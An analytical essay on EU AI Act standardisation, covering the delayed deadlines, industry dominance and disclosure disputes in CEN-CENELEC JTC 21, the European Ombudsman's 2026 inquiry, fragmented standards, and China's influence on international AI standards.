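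Some systems may be exempt from the requirements for much longer than 16 months. The Act's high-risk rules don't apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its maker significantly changes the design. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same model without a conformity assessment. Frequent updates will eventually bring many AI systems under the rules, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption still gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid large changes, even improvements.

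The new dates are fixed, whether or not the remaining standards are ready. If JTC 21 is late again, a provider will have to show in December 2027 that it complies with the Act's general wording, without a presumption of conformity for most requirements. Small companies would probably find this hardest, since they have fewer lawyers and engineers to work out what the wording means in practice. The Commission could fill the gap with common specifications, but these were also late, according to the amending regulation.

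The delay is also relevant to the working group's argument that even informal notice of a future requirement would stimulate investment in certification. The EU gave a much stronger signal, a law with a date in it, but had only one cited standard after more than three years. Firms may well train auditors in response to demand, but demand didn't make a committee agree quickly on how to test an AI system for accuracy or bias.

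## Who writes AI standards, and whose values they carry

Employers usually pay the experts who draft the AI Act's standards in JTC 21, and no standards body does, so organisations that can spare staff for several years have a large advantage. Shankar and Dawson discuss this problem in their article for the Observer Research Foundation. They also discuss two related worries, that small organisations can't navigate so many standards and that China's influence will keep international standards from reflecting democratic values.

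### The cost of taking part

Critics expect large multinationals to dominate standards writing because drafting takes so much knowledge, time and money. Shankar and Dawson agree that leaving the work to such companies would exclude the perspectives of small businesses, indigenous groups, researchers and activists. They want governments to fund pilots and these groups' participation, and to publish guidance that helps small organisations apply the finished standards.

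JTC 21 is a good test of this reply. Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), draws on interviews with 16 of the committee's experts between April and October 2024. They included academics, consumer representatives and staff of small firms, large technology companies and public authorities. All 16 mentioned industry's strong presence, though some thought the committee depended on industry's expertise.

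Gornet also examined the membership list of one working group drafting an umbrella standard on trustworthy AI. Of its 218 members, three in four came from the private sector, and transnational companies employed almost a third of the total. Few members do much of the writing. One interviewee guessed that about fifteen people were active across all the working groups, and another spent 300 hours a year on a single group. Academics who help write standards get no named credit, because standards are anonymous, and they have less time for the papers their careers depend on. *A peek into European standards making for AI* (Gornet and Herman, 2024), an earlier account of the same interviews, reported agreement that AI standards work was short of experts.

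In February 2026 the European Commission gave a different account of the membership, citing a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Both counts could be right. Gornet classed everyone outside government and universities as private, which puts trade unions in the same category as Microsoft. The questionnaire's "independents" could include freelance consultants with corporate clients. The questionnaire also covered the whole committee rather than one working group, and neither count shows who does the drafting.

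The EU already does much of what Shankar and Dawson recommend. It gives an average of about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests in all standardisation, not just AI. The money seems to have helped. Small Business Standards, one of the four, chairs the working group responsible for EN 18286, the quality-management standard. The consumer group ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. The environmental coalition mostly monitors the work.

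None of the four represents university researchers or indigenous groups. Researchers can apply for separate travel grants. One of Gornet's interviewees welcomed this support, but others complained that the grants reached only a few dozen people across all digital technologies and that even established experts often failed to get one.

### Seven objections in ten seconds

One academic told Gornet that within ten seconds of presenting a proposal at a meeting, seven people raised their hands to object. They came from seven countries but worked for the same company, under the same team leader, so a grant wouldn't have solved the academic's problem. Other interviewees had seen similar behaviour.

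The tactic works because most experts join JTC 21 through a national standards body, so a multinational with offices in several countries can place staff in several delegations. The committee also decides by consensus, which its members understand as broad agreement without sustained opposition, so a few persistent objectors can block a proposal or delay it for months.

More funding might have brought a few allies to that meeting, but the academic also needed to be able to point out that the seven objectors were colleagues. At plenary meetings, experts only have to show their name and country, and the academic feared that revealing someone's employer would break the code of conduct. Most working groups now also ask members to show their employer, but a consultant can still name the consultancy without disclosing the client.

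Sixteen interviews can't establish how common such tactics are. Gornet suspected that the interviewees were using the interviews to promote their own positions, especially those who struggled to be heard in the committee. The company's staff might have had good technical reasons to object. But other members can't tell seven independent judgements from one company's position unless they know who employs whom.

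Several interviewees from universities, consumer groups and small firms also accused large companies of keeping standards vague. One complained that an ISO standard defines "performance" as a "measurable result", which gives an auditor nothing to test. But vague wording doesn't prove corporate control, since some civil society experts also preferred general requirements. They thought making companies disclose their choices would protect people's rights better than a threshold set by a committee. According to one interviewee from a small firm, small companies generally want specific instructions, so giving small companies and activists more seats wouldn't necessarily unite them against big companies.

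Consumer groups and trade unions also have less access at the international level. They can join JTC 21 directly but generally have no such right at ISO or IEC, which work through national bodies. About 35% of CEN's publications come from ISO, so a European grant can pay for a consumer expert to comment on a text in Brussels after others have settled most of it internationally.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

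Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) made the dispute over disclosure public. The group, which investigates corporate lobbying, named Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, IBM and Google among the companies pushing for light standards that could weaken the AI Act. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It wanted the experts' employers, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents to be made public.

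The Commission replied that it had no record of the experts' employers, because the standards bodies' online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argued that this ruling doesn't cover drafts and minutes, and that releasing them would damage the commercial interests of CEN-CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards.

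The complainant had proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that such rules, which ban conflicts of interest, would exclude AI providers, who have much of the expertise the committee needs. This is a good reason not to ban company engineers, but it doesn't justify hiding where they work. The Commission said only that somebody would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model.

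The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied on this point. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had taken no position on minutes and participant lists, and asked what legal means the Commission could use to require more openness.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, was reviewing the substance of their work before approving it, and was trying to involve civil society more. But Anjinho encouraged the Commission to use its means to press for more transparent procedures, and made a series of suggestions. The Ombudsman's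 office announced the result two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The Commission's review is a real safeguard. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found, among other problems, requirements at the wrong level of detail. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that is too vague to apply, but it can't easily recover a proposal that a company blocked two years earlier, particularly if nobody outside the committee knows about it.

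The inquiry's outcome also leaves the academic's problem largely unsolved. The Ombudsman can only make suggestions to the Commission, which says the standards bodies are responsible for their own rules of procedure. Shankar and Dawson's advice on funding is sound, but they should also have recommended requiring everyone who drafts a standard to disclose their employer and any client. Disclosure would cost far less than the grants and make them more useful.

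### Too many standards

Shankar and Dawson accept that the field is fragmented. American, European and Chinese organisations default to different standards, and small organisations find it hard to keep up with new ones, let alone apply them. They argue that democratic governments should state publicly, in official guidance and procurement documents, which international standards and certification programmes they consider important. They expect this to concentrate investment on a few programmes and to help governments align with each other.

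Schiff, who teaches the same Purdue course as Shankar, has analysed more than 500 AI standards. In 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, merged more than 7,000 recommended practices from 52 reports into one framework. A ten-person company can't do this work itself. CSET's framework makes the advice easier to use, but a research centre can't tell the company which practices a regulator will accept.

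When the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, it gives small companies the kind of signal Shankar and Dawson want, and the citation also has legal effect. JTC 21 planned its umbrella standard partly so that small companies wouldn't have to read dozens of documents. But by the time of Gornet's interviews, the draft contained hundreds of requirements, and one expert expected it to end up as a guide to other standards.

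Companies that also sell outside Europe have the European standards to deal with as well as international ones. By November 2024 the AI committee run by ISO and IEC had published 31 standards and was working on 36 more. A small firm may now need EN 18286 for the French market and ISO/IEC 42001 because its Canadian customers ask for it.

The vocabulary also differs. ISO and IEC define trustworthiness as the ability to verifiably meet stakeholders' expectations, while the Commission's expert group on AI defined a trustworthy system as one that is lawful, ethical and robust. A system that reliably helps an employer screen out older applicants might meet the employer's expectations but would fail the European definition. JTC 21 is under pressure to match both vocabularies because CEN has agreed to adopt ISO's standards where possible and the Commission will cite only standards that fit the Act.

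Shankar and Dawson want standards to be international in scope and legislatures to set the aims, but these goals can conflict. They write that democracies will, and should, incorporate international standards into their laws in different ways, which assumes that one standard can serve several laws. But ISO/IEC 42001 couldn't serve the AI Act. Where legislatures' aims differ, some standards will have to differ too, though governments could still share test methods and set their own limits.

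### China and democratic values

The remaining objection is that international AI standards can't realistically be expected to reflect democratic values, given China's efforts to shape them. Shankar and Dawson describe reports that the Chinese government places sympathetic people in key positions, funds delegates from favoured companies such as Huawei, and sometimes requires Chinese organisations to vote as a bloc regardless of technical merit. In its May 2023 standards strategy, the Biden administration similarly accused China of using proxy companies to promote standards designed to entrench its market dominance. American lawmakers are more worried because China also supplies much of the digital infrastructure in emerging markets.

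Shankar and Dawson present these as allegations and don't cite an AI standard that China has distorted. They reply that international standardisation has always been political. The United States, for example, prefers to let business lead, while the EU prefers partnerships between public bodies and companies. They want democracies to put much more effort into standards work, with a larger role for democracies in emerging markets, such as India. They also recommend watching China's activities, responding when necessary, and cooperating with China on particular standards where both sides benefit and the result is open and interoperable.

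They also warn that if democracies treat every Chinese contribution as a threat, the global AI economy could split into separate blocs, and engineers used to working across borders might stop contributing. JTC 21's shortage of active experts makes the second risk more serious.

An older dispute supports their point about politics. In 2006 ISO and IEC adopted a standard format for office documents that IBM and others supported. Microsoft, like IBM an American company, then proposed its own format, which failed at first but became a standard in 2008. Critics alleged vote buying and committee stuffing, and IBM reportedly threatened to leave the standards body.

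Gornet's interviews support this. Some interviewees said that Chinese companies hire consultants who don't reveal their clients, partly to counter American firms' influence. One added that American companies do it too, but that Chinese companies pay several times as much. The seven objectors who shared a team leader acted much like the Chinese organisations accused in the reports of voting as a block. A disclosure rule would help against both without requiring a committee to decide which countries are trustworthy.

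Greater participation by democracies would not by itself settle whose values a standard carries. The United States already holds the secretariat of the ISO and IEC committee on AI, yet some European experts distrust the committee's standards because they place less emphasis on fundamental rights than the EU does. One interviewee objected that the committee's definition of transparency covers an AI system's outputs but not the system itself, which suits companies that don't want outsiders to examine their systems.

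The EU's treatment of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests a better answer than the one Shankar and Dawson give. The EU didn't have to win every argument at ISO, because the Commission could turn down the finished standard and ask for another. A government that can do this can risk cooperating with China or American companies on a standard it may later reject. But it needs officials who understand the subject and a market big enough that companies will follow its separate rules. Many of the emerging democracies that Shankar and Dawson want to involve have neither, so they depend much more on what the international committees decide.
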